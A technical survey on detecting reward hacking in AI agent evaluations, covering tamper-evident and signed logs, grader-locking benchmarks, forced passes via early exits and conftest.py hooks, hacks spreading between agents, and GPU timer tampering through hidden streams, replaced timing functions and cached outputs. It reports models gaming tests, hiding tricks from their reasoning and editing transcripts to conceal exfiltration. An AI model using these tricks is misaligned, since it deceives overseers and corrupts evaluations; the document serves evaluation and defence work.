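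Deleting records from the end of the log is even easier. If the third record is removed, the chain ends in 50 and every remaining hash is still correct. To detect this, the reader needs to know the final hash, the number of records, or that the log should finish with a closing record.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, address a harder case, in which an attacker takes over the machine that writes the log. An earlier version of their work, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the method. The machine shares a starting key, `A_0`, with a trusted machine. For each entry it does two things:

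```
Z_j = MAC(A_j, Y_j)
A_(j+1) = H(A_j)
```

`Y_j` is the current value of the hash chain. `MAC` is a message authentication code, a short value that only someone with the key can calculate. The machine then erases the old key. An attacker who takes over after entry j finds only the key `A_(j+1)` and can't run the hash function backwards to get the earlier keys. The attacker can delete old entries but can't forge replacements, and the trusted machine will find the gap when it next checks the log.

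Schneier and Kelsey say that after the takeover, the attacker can make the machine log anything, and that no cryptographic method can physically prevent the deletion of log entries. They also say that their scheme is unnecessary if the machine has a reliable, fast connection to a trusted one, because it can send each entry there immediately. An agent's container usually has such a connection to its host, so changing keys are more useful for an agent on a remote machine that is often offline.

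Long simple chains are slow to check, because verifying an old record means recalculating every hash after it. A Merkle tree is faster to check. It is built by hashing each record, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one top hash remains. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, changing any record changes every hash above it, up to the top one. According to *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), the length of a proof that a record is in the log grows with the logarithm of the number of records, so a log of a million records needs a proof of about 20 hashes.

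*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) uses this kind of tree for logs kept by someone the readers don't trust. The logger has to prove that individual events are still in the log and that the current version is consistent with the versions readers saw before. The system handled more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits per second. That would be ample for tool calls, though a system-call trace from many containers could produce events faster. The guarantee covers only events recorded before the logger became dishonest, and it depends on someone carrying out the audits.

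### Signatures and key custody

A digital signature protects the final hash without requiring every reader to have kept a copy of it. The signer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. For published results, a signature is more practical than a message authentication code, because a reader who can verify such a code also has the key needed to forge one.

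Tracekit, also by Ghosh, applies these methods to coding agents. In Ghosh's experiments, its signer runs on the host and signs a commitment to the arguments and results of every tool call. A commitment is a value that fixes the content without revealing it. To check a verdict later, a program verifies the signatures, compares each tool call with its commitment, checks the hashes of the evidence files, and reruns the same rules. It then compares the new verdict with the signed one. All 1,275 verdicts from the main study matched. This confirms that the published verdicts follow from the evidence and the rules, but not that the rules classify the runs correctly.

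Ghosh also tested what happens when the agent can edit its own transcript. A scripted agent read a fake password, tried to send it out, and rewrote the transcript to hide both calls. A simple keyword program, standing in for a transcript monitor, flagged nothing in the altered transcript, but the signed record still contained the calls. Ghosh then deleted the records of those calls from the signed bundle and updated its list of hashes to match, and verification failed.

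However, the harness had kept an ordinary, unsigned copy of the transcript outside the agent's reach, and the keyword program caught just as much from this copy as Ghosh's rules did from the signed record. The attack failed because the log was stored where the agent couldn't change it. The signature protected the record from people who might edit it later. Real agents may rarely attempt this attack. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 never touched its transcript in 40 runs, although 40 runs are too few to rule out a rate of up to about 9%.

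A signature proves only that someone with the private key signed the record. If the agent can read the key, or can make the signer accept invented events, it can produce false records with valid signatures. The evaluator can also produce such records. Ghosh assumes the keys stay on the host but admits key custody is "asserted, not proven". Ghosh published the SHA-256 digest of each bundle from the three main studies. These digests would expose changes made after publication, but not earlier ones.

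The record also has to be true when the signer receives it. John Kelsey said of his own method, in a message quoted in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), that cryptographic logs work only if the logging machine is trustworthy when it writes them. The logger also has to observe events correctly. If it misses a file access, the record will be incomplete but its signature will still be valid.

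### Identical records, identical verdicts

Even a complete and accurate log limits what a rule can decide. A rule `R` applied to a record `E` gives the verdict `R(E)`. If two runs leave the same record, `E_a` = `E_b`, then `R(E_a)` = `R(E_b)`, even if the agents did different things. To tell those runs apart, the evaluator has to record something else, not write a better rule.

Zheng and colleagues describe a task in which the agent has to group telecom records that belong to the same customer. In one run, the agent worked out the groups from the supplied data. In another, it found the hidden labels online and converted them into the required format. Both runs passed and received the same reward. If two such agents submitted identical groupings, a record of only the submission and test results would not show which one had used the hidden labels.

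A network log would distinguish these two runs, although the check would still need a way to identify the downloaded file as containing the answers. The log would not catch an agent that had memorised the labels during training and wrote plausible code to produce them, because that agent could leave the same record as an honest one.

In other cases, the same action can be a legitimate fix or tampering. One agent might correct a mistake in test_solution.py, while another changes the expected value to match its own bug. If the record contains only the word "changed", the two edits look identical. A diff would show the new values, but the rule would also need the correct value to distinguish the edits.

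The same limit applies to a transcript monitor. If the records it reads are identical, any difference in its ratings is due to chance. To compare rules and monitors fairly, evaluators should therefore give both the same information, or at least report which had more.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses a related limit on which policies a program can enforce by watching another program and stopping it. Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the result. It must be possible to judge compliance from the sequence of actions alone, and a run that has violated the policy must not be able to become compliant later. Computer scientists call such a policy a safety property. The slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* give "Only Alice can read file F" as an example. Policies that fail the test include "Every request is serviced", a requirement that one value not be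 correlated with another, and a fixed average execution time.

"Never write to test_solution.py" is a safety property, so a monitor can stop the agent at the first forbidden write. "The tests must finish" is not a safety property, because tests that are still running might yet finish. Checking the log after the process has ended can show whether they did, and can therefore catch an early exit that a monitor watching for forbidden actions would miss.

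The example about correlated values helps explain why copied answers are so difficult to detect. An agent's answer depends on the hidden labels if it would have submitted something different had the labels been different, and the record of one run doesn't show what it would have submitted. Held-out tests supply some of this information for special-casing. For copied answers, evaluators usually settle for a stricter rule that an agent can break in a single run, such as "never open the labels file". This rule flags an agent that opened the file but ignored its contents, and it misses one that found the same labels in an unlisted copy.

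## Controlled experiments on edited graders, forbidden reads and forced passes

Recorded cases show which tricks agents have used, but not how reliably a check would catch them, because nobody knows how many cases went unnoticed. Experimenters can estimate that reliability better by deciding in advance what an agent can change and, in some runs, by scripting the cheating themselves.

### Edited graders and forbidden reads

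Atinafu and Cohen's RewardHackingAgents is a benchmark built around machine-learning work. In each episode, the agent patches code, trains a model on one of three tasks and reports a single score for the model's performance on held-out data. The agent can inflate this score by editing the grader so that it calculates or reports the wrong value, or by letting its training code read the held-out data.

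Atinafu and Cohen ran a scripted attacker that carried out fixed attacks and a benign control that did the task without cheating. They also ran two designs of "natural" agent to see what an agent does without a script for cheating. They used two small language models in these roles, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and a version of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 (7 billion parameters). Both are far weaker than o3, the model in METR's cases.

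The benchmark collects three kinds of evidence: a digest of the grader, a file-access log and a trusted reference score. Each kind has a blind spot that another covers:

| What happened | Grader's digest | Access log | Reported and trusted scores | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent edited the grader to inflate the score | Changed | Clean | Differ | Tampering |
| Training code read the held-out data | Unchanged | Forbidden read | Agree | Leakage |
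| The score drifted for some other reason | Unchanged | Clean | Differ | Inconclusive |

The scores in the second row agree because the trained model had already seen the held-out examples and gets them right. An untouched grader will give the same model the same inflated score. An evaluator who relied on recomputing scores would therefore miss the leakage, however well the trusted copy of the grader was protected.

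Atinafu and Cohen tested the scripted attacks under four regimes, which differ in what they prevent.

| Regime | Attack on the grader | Attack on the held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Everything editable | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Grader locked to its original digest | Blocked | Succeeds |
| Held-out data closed to training code | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Both defences | Blocked | Blocked |

When everything was editable, the attacks succeeded in all 120 episodes for each model. Each defence alone blocked one attack route but left the other fully open. Using both defences reduced the successes to 0 of 120.

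These figures are less precise than they look. A script that makes the same edit 120 times will get much the same result each time, so the repetitions show that the lock works against that edit but give little evidence about others. Atinafu and Cohen state that their defences do not cover poisoning the training data or distorting the score without changing the grader's digest. They also exclude escapes from the workspace into the operating system.

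### False alarms and unexplained gaps

The benign control produced no false positives in any regime. But in the fully editable regime, the reported and trusted scores differed in 7 of 120 honest TinyLlama episodes (5.8%) and 4 of 120 honest Qwen episodes (3.3%). The benchmark labelled these runs inconclusive because the digests and access logs showed nothing wrong.

A simpler rule that treated every gap as tampering would have wrongly flagged all 11, or 4.6% of the honest runs in that regime. In section 1's example, where about 0.3% of runs cheat, a false-positive rate that high would produce roughly 15 false flags for every true one. Requiring a second piece of evidence avoids this but leaves some runs undecided.

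The scripted control is also easier to classify than a real agent would be. It never fixes a bug in the grader or adds its own tests, whereas Houlamy and colleagues saw honest agents fix bugs in test files and add tests. A rule that protects the grader's digest would flag a bug fix to the grader, and a zero false-positive rate on the scripted control doesn't show how often this would happen with real agents.

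### Did natural agents tamper half the time?

Atinafu and Cohen report that the natural agents tried to tamper with the grader in half of their episodes, but never succeeded once it was locked, and never tried to read the held-out data.

A tampering rate of exactly 0.5 across two agent designs is suspicious, because it would also result if the designs ran equally often and one always edited the grader while the other never did. The rate would then reflect one agent's design and provide almost no evidence of how often a language model chooses to cheat. A real tendency to cheat would probably vary between tasks and between models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Even an agent with a 50% chance of attempting to tamper in each episode would do so in exactly 60 of 120 episodes only about 7% of the time.

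This isn't proof, because the pooled figure has other possible explanations and the abstract gives it only as "about 50%". But without a separate rate for each design, the figure shouldn't serve as an estimate of how common tampering is. Atinafu and Cohen caution that their result reflects their prompts and tasks and is not a general claim about agents.

The absence of forbidden reads is also hard to interpret. The access log runs inside the episode's own Python process, so it could have missed a read by a shell command. Atinafu and Cohen acknowledge this gap and suggest tracing system calls instead. Still, it seems more likely that these small models never attempted a forbidden read.

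Using both defences increased the median episode time by about 2% in the benign runs. With natural agents, locking the grader increased episode time by 25–31%, depending on the model. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the added time to integrity checks and the trusted score, but the fully locked benign runs also had these, so they alone don't explain the difference. The natural agents' episodes may have been shorter, which would make the same fixed overhead a larger share of the total. Evaluators planning a large set of runs should measure the overhead on their own agents before relying on the 2% figure.

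### Grading the same code twice

None of this evidence would reveal the early exit in section 1's example, because the grader stays intact and an untouched copy would produce the same false pass. Recomputing the score helps here only if the second grader works differently from the first.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues build their test on this principle in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. Their agents solve programming-contest problems by writing a function that takes a string and returns a string. A harness saves the function and any other files the agent supplies to a shared directory. The ordinary grader adds at most ten assertions and runs pytest in that directory. The strict grader loads the solution in an isolated subprocess without pytest, calls the function on the same inputs, and compares the returned values with the expected ones as text.

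The strict grader defeats three tricks, each for a different reason:

| Trick | Under the ordinary grader | Under the strict grader |
|---|---|---|
| Early exit | The process ends with code 0 before an assertion can fail | The function returns no value, which counts as a failure |
| Always-equal object | Every equality assertion succeeds | The comparison uses text, so the object's equality method has no effect |
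| Hook in conftest.py | Pytest loads the file, which reports failed tests as passed | Nothing loads the file |

The always-equal object is fully blocked only if the comparison runs outside the subprocess. Code inside the subprocess could replace the comparison function, much as o3 replaced its evaluator.

A third component, a static detector, searches the submitted files for the three tricks without running them. Hu and colleagues count a submission `s` as a confirmed reward hack only under this condition:

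```
D(s) is not empty   and   E_ordinary(s) = 1   and   E_strict(s) = 0
```

`D(s)` is the set of tricks that the detector finds, and 1 means that a grader passes the submission. For code that the ordinary grader has passed, this leaves four combinations:

| Detector finds a trick? | Strict grader | What merge() might contain | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Fails | `os._exit(0)` on the first line | Yes |
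| Yes | Passes | A correct solution, with `os._exit(0)` in a branch that the tests never run | No |
| No | Fails | A trick missing from the list, or a correct answer in an unexpected format | No |
| No | Passes | A correct solution, or a special case | No |

The second row shows why an exit call in the code isn't enough to prove tampering. Programmers use exit calls for ordinary reasons, such as ending a block that runs only when someone starts the file from the command line. Pytest imports the file without running that block, so an exit call there has no effect on the score.

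The third row shows why a disagreement between the graders isn't enough to prove tampering either. An honest merge() might return [(1.0, 5.0)]. Python treats 1.0 and 1 as equal, so the assertion succeeds, but a text comparison could fail. A trick that the detector isn't built to catch would produce the same disagreement.

Requiring both signals makes a false positive depend on a coincidence. Suppose 2% of honest submissions contain a harmless exit call and 3% fail the strict grader because of their format. If the two are unrelated, only 0.06% of honest submissions will have both problems. (These percentages are for illustration and do not come from the experiments.)

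The main gap is in the fourth row. The strict grader uses the same test inputs as the ordinary one, and the agents saw those tests in their prompts, so a solution with hard-coded answers passes both. Hu and colleagues found that hard-coding was the main reason their trained Qwen models ever passed the strict grader. Catching it requires inputs the agents haven't seen, like the held-out tests that *EvilGenie* uses alongside language-model judges and a check for edited test files.

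Still, an agent can't evade the criterion just by recognising which grader is running. A submission that behaved honestly only under the strict grader would have to return the right values there, by solving the problem, storing the answers or attacking that grader.

### How accurate are the labels?

To validate the criterion, Hu and colleagues randomly chose 200 early exits and 200 conftest.py hooks from the submissions the criterion had confirmed. They inspected all 400 by hand and agreed with every label. An error rate above about 0.75% would probably have produced at least one mistake in this sample, so the labels are very precise for these two tricks. The sample contained no always-equal objects, so the criterion's accuracy on them is unmeasured.

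The audit started from positive labels, so it doesn't give a false-positive rate, but a control condition helps estimate one. In that condition, an untrained planning model wrote plans for 13 coding models, each of which tried 163 problems three times. None of those 6,357 attempts received a positive label. If the agents were all honest, the false-positive rate was probably below 0.05%.

That rate may not hold for ordinary software work. Someone solving a contest problem has almost no reason to write a conftest.py file or code that ends the process, but many real repositories contain both. The criterion relies on harmless matches being rare, but the detector would find more of them in these repositories, and they could become common. A strict grader that never loads conftest.py would also fail legitimate tests that depend on it.

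The detector's recall is the larger unknown. In a later experiment, Hu and colleagues checked by hand which of the submissions that passed the strict grader were genuine solutions. They report no similar check of submissions that passed only the ordinary grader and that the detector did not flag, which is where any missed forced passes would be. For the trained models, known tricks explain most of the gap between the two graders' pass rates, which suggests that the detector found most of the forced passes. The rest of the gap could come from unknown tricks or from honest solutions that the strict grader rejected.

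Other tricks certainly exist. The rules in *FrogNano* (2026), a report on training a small coding agent, also cover start-up files and PYTEST_ADDOPTS, an environment variable that passes extra options to pytest. An agent could also disguise an exit call, for example by assembling the function's name from two strings. The strict grader would fail any submission that used one of these tricks to hide a wrong answer, but the detector might miss the trick and leave the submission unconfirmed. It would be sensible to report the disagreements alongside the confirmed cases and review them, because new tricks would appear among them.

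### Forced passes after training

Hu and colleagues applied the criterion to four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model with reinforcement learning on 1,461 difficult problems and rewarded it for passing the ordinary grader. The strict grader did not affect the reward, so the models had no incentive to evade it. The experiment therefore tests whether the criterion detects tricks that training encouraged but did not teach the models to hide.

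In one version, the prompt described the three tricks, with wording that ranged from inviting their use to saying that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them. The ordinary pass rate rose under every wording while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Almost all the passes were reward hacks, mainly early exits. Forbidding the tricks delayed them and made them somewhat less common.

In the other version, the prompt didn't mention reward hacking. Before the reinforcement learning, each model had been trained on about 47,000 synthetic documents containing facts about the tricks, including that using them was misaligned. All four models learned to force passes anyway. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly used early exits, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B most often used conftest.py hooks. The smaller Qwen model also learned to exit early, but it started later and did it less often.

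The models often kept this out of their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that the reasoning concealed the trick in all of Gemma's confirmed hacks and 99.6% of Llama's. For the two Qwen models, the reasoning hid the trick or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of cases. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 93.3% of a sample of 150 hacks from the larger Qwen model. The trick was always in the submitted code, because a submission only counts as a hack if the detector finds a trick in its code. The figures are therefore good evidence against relying on reasoning alone, but they can't be used to estimate how often both the code and the reasoning conceal a trick.

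### Tricks that spread between agents

An undetected forced pass can also mislead other agents. Hu and colleagues tested 14 models that they had not trained to cheat. They showed the models ten solutions to other problems and said that each had passed the automated grader. The solutions came from the trained Qwen model, which mostly used hooks, or from Gemma, which mostly used early exits. The 14 models then wrote their own solutions.

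| Model | Confirmed hacks after Qwen's solutions (mostly hooks) | Confirmed hacks after Gemma's solutions (mostly early exits) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The other seven models stayed below 4%. Hu and colleagues suggest that hooks spread more easily because a conftest.py file looks like a useful part of the test setup, while a bare exit call has no apparent connection with the problem. A simple rule can catch the hook more easily than the exit call, because the hook needs a new file.

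Checking only an agent's first attempt would underestimate the problem, which is a good reason to check every submission. GPT-5.5 almost never copied a trick on its first attempt, but some of those attempts failed the ordinary grader. When it had seen ten of Qwen's solutions and retried with the error messages, it produced a confirmed hack in 24.9% of these cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 19.2%. These percentages cover only problems where the first attempt failed, so they aren't directly comparable with the table.

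One agent can also pass the trick to another as advice. When the trained Qwen model wrote plans in plain language and revised them after failures, between 2.0% and 40.9% of problems led to a confirmed hack, depending on which model wrote the code. With an untrained planner, the highest rate was 1.0%. A file check on the planner would find nothing wrong, because the planner writes no code, but a check on the final submission works regardless of which agent proposed the trick.

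On hard problems, the early exit became harder to spot by reading the code as it passed from one Gemini 3.1 Pro agent to the next. The agents placed it in otherwise normal code and justified it with increasingly persuasive comments. After six steps, this code led Qwen3-235B to cheat in 87.1% of its submissions, compared with 15.6% for Gemma's original version.

Such comments have no effect on the strict grader, which checks only what the function returns. Language-model reviewers blocked most hacks in the experiments, but most of the reviewers let more through when told that all the tests had passed. Even the reviewers that accepted almost no hacks rejected some genuine solutions.

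### How good does a check have to be?

Hu and colleagues also derive a condition for stopping the spread. Suppose each agent sees `k` earlier solutions that passed the ordinary grader, and a small fraction `x` of these are hacked. The chance that an agent sees one hacked solution is approximately `kx`. Let `θ` be the probability that it then produces a hack. Let `u` be the probability that it passes without hacking when it has seen no hacked solutions. If agents never invent the hack independently, the hacked fraction of the next agent's passing solutions is approximately

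```
kxθ / u = Rx,   where R = kθ / u
```

While hacks are rare, they become more common if `R` is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. Larger numbers of hacks can spread even when `R` is below 1. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, Hu and colleagues estimated `R` at 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the hacked code came with justifications, and below 1 when it did not.

Now add a check that decides which solutions the next agent can see. If it accepts a hack with probability `a_H` and any other passing solution with probability `a_N`, then `R` becomes

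```
R × a_H / a_N
```

A rule that accepts every honest solution must let through less than 1/3.40 of the hacks, or 29%, to stop the spread, so its recall must exceed 71%. If the true `R` is at the top of the confidence interval, recall must exceed 84%.

False positives make it harder to stop hacks from spreading, because they remove honest solutions that would dilute the hacked ones. A rule that catches 80% of hacks and accepts all other passing solutions reduces `R` to 3.40 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the hacks die out. A reviewer that catches the same share of hacks but rejects 40% of the other solutions reduces `R` only to 3.40 × 0.2/0.6 = 1.13, and the hacks continue to spread. Both calculations assume that the check doesn't change how agents write code, which could be false if agents learn from its rejections.

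## Timer tampering counted in GPU-kernel benchmarks

The most detailed counts of timer tampering come from GPU-kernel benchmarks. In these benchmarks, the agent must make a small GPU program run faster, so its reward is based on measured runtime. The submitted code usually runs in the same process as the clock, as in section 1's example, so it can tamper with the clock.

*KREX* (2026), a system for running such benchmarks on shared GPUs, describes a typical run in which the harness loads its libraries, compiles the kernel, compares the kernel's output with a reference, runs the kernel a few times to warm up, and then times repeated runs. In a representative workload, the timed runs took 0.22 of the total 2.6 seconds. An evaluator can therefore add many checks outside the timed part without affecting the measured time. However, correctness and speed are measured in different runs, and the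 code may not do the same work in both.

### Events, streams and synchronisation

A GPU takes its work from a queue called a stream. The main program adds a task to the stream and carries on without waiting for the result. To time a kernel, the harness puts a marker, called an event, into the stream before the kernel and another after it. The GPU records the time when it reaches each event, and the difference between the two times is the runtime.

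A program can create several streams so that the GPU can work on independent tasks at the same time. An event in one stream doesn't wait for work in another unless the program synchronises them by making one wait for the other to finish.

KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks from Stanford, timed submissions in this order in 2025:

```
1  record the start event on the main stream
2  run the submission
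3  record the end event on the main stream
4  wait for the GPU to finish everything
```

Suppose a kernel needs 90 microseconds and the submission runs it on a second stream. The main stream is almost empty, so the GPU might reach the end event after 2 microseconds. Line 4 then waits for the rest of the work, so the output is complete when the harness checks it, but the timer has already stopped. If the harness waits for the second stream before line 3, the reading is about 90 microseconds.

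Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *CUDA-L1*, when they used reinforcement learning to train a model on the KernelBench tasks. At first, 82 of the 250 generated implementations (32.8%) used extra streams to escape the timer, which produced an overall speedup of 18 times. Changing the prompt was not enough to stop this, so they made the harness wait for the submission's streams before recording the end event. Their final average speedup was 3.12 times, with a median of 1.42. The extra streams may not explain the whole drop from 18, because the researchers also closed other loopholes and changed how they calculated the reward.

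The 32.8% rate comes from a model whose training rewarded the trick, so it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent would use it. The published repair waits for each stream on a list, so it works only if the list is complete. Waiting for the whole GPU is safer. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that optimise code, stops its clock only after synchronising the GPU and the software that manages the processor's threads.

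Li and colleagues also reran suspiciously fast kernels on a second GPU of the same type and accepted the result if the two measurements differed by less than 10%. This is a good test for random timing errors, but it wouldn't expose a hidden stream, because the same code would give nearly the same false reading on both GPUs.

### What *SOL-ExecBench* rejected

*SOL-ExecBench*, which NVIDIA published in March 2026, has 235 problems taken from 124 AI models. Its developers ran groups of agents on every problem to obtain strong solutions for comparison. The benchmark's checks rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) for reward hacking, which implies about 4,060 submissions in total.

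| What the submission did | Number | Share of all submissions | Was the clock reading true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less precise numbers than the task required | 259 | 6.4% | Yes |
| Replaced a timing function | 134 | 3.3% | No |
| Ran work on an unrecorded stream | 100 | 2.5% | Only for the recorded stream |
| Reused an earlier output | 67 | 1.6% | Yes, but for copying a stored answer |

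If each submission appears in only one category, the other 29 used rarer tricks, such as moving work to a hidden thread or skipping the calculation after the first successful check.

Replaced timing functions account for 23% of the rejections, so an evaluator who checked only those functions could have missed more than three quarters of the hacks. Lower precision, the largest category, isn't timer tampering. It does make the kernel faster, but the answer may be less accurate than the task requires. Whether lower precision counts as cheating depends on the benchmark's rules. *SOL-ExecBench* permits it when the input and output types match and the result stays within a tight tolerance.

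Recall and the false-positive rate can't be calculated from these counts, because nobody knows how many hacks the checks missed, and *SOL-ExecBench* doesn't report how many honest submissions they rejected. The submissions also weren't independent, because after each round the developers showed the valid solutions to the next group of agents. A trick was therefore more likely to spread if the checks missed it. Forced passes also spread in the experiments of Hu and colleagues.

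### Rules for functions, threads and streams

*SOL-ExecBench* checks for replaced timing functions using the address comparison described in section 1. The check takes little compute, and there is no obvious reason for a legitimate kernel to fail it.

The harness has to record the original addresses before it imports the submission. Python runs much of a file's code when it imports the file, so a submission could replace the clock before the harness calls the kernel. *KernelAudit* (2026), a method for auditing the graders of GPU kernels, records the identities of the clock, event and synchronisation functions before the import. It fails a submission for changing them only if it can attribute the change to that submission, which requires running the code in isolation with the harness in a known state.

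The check covers only the functions on its list, and only at the moments when it runs. The o3 kernel that METR found could restore the synchronisation function, so a matching address at the end of a run is weaker evidence of no tampering than a changed address is of tampering. The evaluator's stored addresses are also in the same process as the submission, which might therefore be able to change them.

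*SOL-ExecBench* monitors the number of active threads to catch work hidden in the background. A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside the main program, so it can keep calculating after the timed function has returned. But ordinary libraries also start threads, so the check can flag legitimate submissions. *KernelAudit* records threads as a signal but doesn't reject a submission because of them, which seems better unless the evaluator knows how many threads a run without tampering would use.

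*SOL-ExecBench* forces synchronisation so that the measured time includes work hidden in other streams, and it bans submissions from using multiple streams. Synchronisation is the fairer defence because it allows multiple streams and still times all the work. But it depends on the synchronisation function being genuine, so it also needs the address check.

*SOL-ExecBench* acknowledges that its ban on multiple streams may prevent submitted kernels from fully reproducing the scoring baseline, because the tool that compiled the baseline can use streams. The paper accepts this limitation because large language-model kernels usually gain little from multiple streams. That argument wouldn't hold for a benchmark of many small, independent tasks, where overlapping the work could be the best honest solution. *CANN Bench*, the benchmark for Huawei's processors, also restricts multiple streams, because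 its software can't yet observe all of them reliably across versions.

*KernelAudit* takes a less drastic approach, timing the submission with and without forced synchronisation, in a random order. It then divides the median time with synchronisation by the median time without it. In the example above, the ratio would be 90/2 = 45, whereas a legitimate kernel on the main stream should have a ratio near 1. *KernelAudit* can withhold its certificate because of a high ratio, but it never treats the ratio as proof of tampering, because a test on a known case didn't show that the comparison was strong enough for that.

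To check for random variation, *KernelAudit* times two copies of the same reference kernel against each other before reporting a speedup. The 95% interval for the ratio of their times must include 1 and be no wider than 0.1. With an interval from 0.85 to 1.15, for example, the measurements are too noisy to support a claimed 10% speedup, even if nobody has tampered with the timer.

### Rules for inputs and outputs

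A kernel can record a misleadingly short time even when the timer is accurate. *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* describes an entry in a public GPU competition that briefly ranked with a time of 1.203 milliseconds. The entry had stored its results, so it didn't solve the problem during the timed interval, and the functions that read the time could have been intact. The fastest version without stored results took 29.932 milliseconds.

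*SOL-ExecBench* tests correctness several times with random inputs, which catches code that computes its output once and reuses it. Before each timed run, it clears the GPU's cache and makes a fresh copy of the input. Some submissions recognised an input by its memory address, and a fresh copy can get an old address if the program reuses the memory. The harness therefore shifts the address by 256 bytes on every run.

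Shifting addresses doesn't help if the submission recognises inputs by their values, so *HPCAgent-Bench* changes the values as well. Its timed runs cycle through six secret sets of inputs (four in the published experiments), and it checks the output again, so an answer left over from the previous run will be wrong. This still wouldn't catch a submission that stored a separate answer for each set. Using new values on every run would be stronger, but would require generating and checking more data.

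*CANN Bench* can run a second correctness trial with fresh inputs, but its default leaderboard process doesn't. Each task has 20 public test cases and 80 hidden ones. Like other held-out tests, the hidden cases catch memorised answers, but they don't by themselves catch code that calculates the answer to a hidden case once and reuses it during timing.

A submission can also postpone work until after the timer stops by returning an object that looks like a finished tensor but calculates its values only when the harness compares them with the reference. *SOL-ExecBench* and *CANN Bench* ban tensor subclasses, which also prevents this trick. Li and colleagues additionally check that the output has allocated memory and is on the right device.

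Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* lists kernels that compute nothing but pass because the grader reads memory that still contains the reference answer. The output rules above would accept this leftover answer because its type is right and the memory exists. To prevent this, the grader has to clear that memory or keep the reference answer in another process. *SOL-ExecBench* prepares its reference outputs separately and runs each submission in its own subprocess.

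In another *SOL-ExecBench* case, a submission used a standard feature that records GPU work and replays it. The calculation ran during the recording, so the output was correct. But the recording was empty because a library had not been given the stream that PyTorch was recording, so the timed replays did nothing. A programmer could make the same mistake by accident. Checking the output of a timed replay on new inputs would reject the result without anyone having to decide what the agent intended.

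### What the rules left to a language model

*SOL-ExecBench* also has a language model read the source code of every submission before running it. The developers rely on this judge for patterns that they consider too complex or well disguised for their runtime rules:

- parallel work started through a PyTorch feature for splitting off tasks
- streams that the code creates as it runs
- "semantic" caching, which presumably recognises an input by its content
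- unauthorised reading or writing of files

A rule could cover some of this. For example, a system-call trace during the correctness check would record the file access. Recognising a cache from its source code is harder, because programs store intermediate results for many legitimate reasons.

The total of 589 combines the judge's rejections with those of the runtime rules, and the category names don't separate them. The address check can detect a replaced timing function, but the judge may already have detected the replacement in the code and rejected the submission. The 134 cases therefore don't measure how well the address check works. To measure that, the developers would have to run every submission through both methods, even if the first rejects it, and publish the overlap.

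Some submissions contained machine code that the agent had already compiled, so the judge could not see what the program did by reading the source. *CANN Bench* sends such files to a person for review. *SOL-ExecBench* also has a person check every solution before adopting it as a new baseline, because new exploits still appear.

### A limit on how fast a kernel can be

The checks so far look for particular tricks. A physical bound doesn't need to know the trick. A GPU can carry out only so many operations per second and move only so many bytes per second, so a task that needs a known amount of both has a minimum runtime. *SOL-ExecBench* calls this the speed-of-light bound and calculates it as

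```
T_SOL = max(operations / peak operations per second,
            bytes / peak bytes per second)
```

In one of its examples, a kernel has to move about 126 megabytes, which takes roughly 0.016 milliseconds at the GPU's peak of 8 terabytes per second. The calculation takes at least 0.06 milliseconds. The GPU can do both at once, so the kernel's minimum runtime is the larger figure, 0.06 milliseconds.

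The score compares the kernel's measured runtime, `T_k`, with this bound and with the runtime of a baseline solution, `T_b`:

```
S = (T_b - T_SOL) / ((T_k - T_SOL) + (T_b - T_SOL))
```

A kernel that only matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. Suppose the baseline takes 100 microseconds, the bound is 50, and the submitted kernel really takes 90:

| Reported runtime | Calculation | Score | Result of the bound check |
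|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (honest) | 50 / (40 + 50) | 0.56 | Passes |
| 55 (false) | 50 / (5 + 50) | 0.91 | Passes |
| 10 (false) | 50 / (−40 + 50) | 5.00 | Breaks the bound and triggers an audit |

The check catches a false time only if it is below the bound, so a false clock can report anything between 50 and 90 without being caught. The gap between the true time and the bound can be much larger. Some solutions in *SOL-ExecBench* were ten times faster than PyTorch's version but still more than ten times slower than the bound, so a false clock could have made them look another ten times faster without failing the check.

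The evaluator should also apply the bound before calculating the score, because the formula can give a negative or undefined score for runtimes below the bound. *CANN Bench* uses the same formula and says that it remains well defined for these runtimes, with scores that grow past 1. But if the baseline takes 80 microseconds instead of 100, a reported runtime of 10 gives 30 / (−40 + 30) = −3, and a reported runtime of 20 leads to division by zero. A leaderboard that flags only scores above 1 would miss the −3.

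A kernel may break the bound without cheating. *SOL-ExecBench* calculates its bound from the shapes of the inputs and ignores their values, so an honest kernel might beat it by exploiting repeated or structured data. The bound may also be wrong. *CANN Bench* flags these cases and has someone investigate whether the problem lies in the bound, the measurement or the submission.

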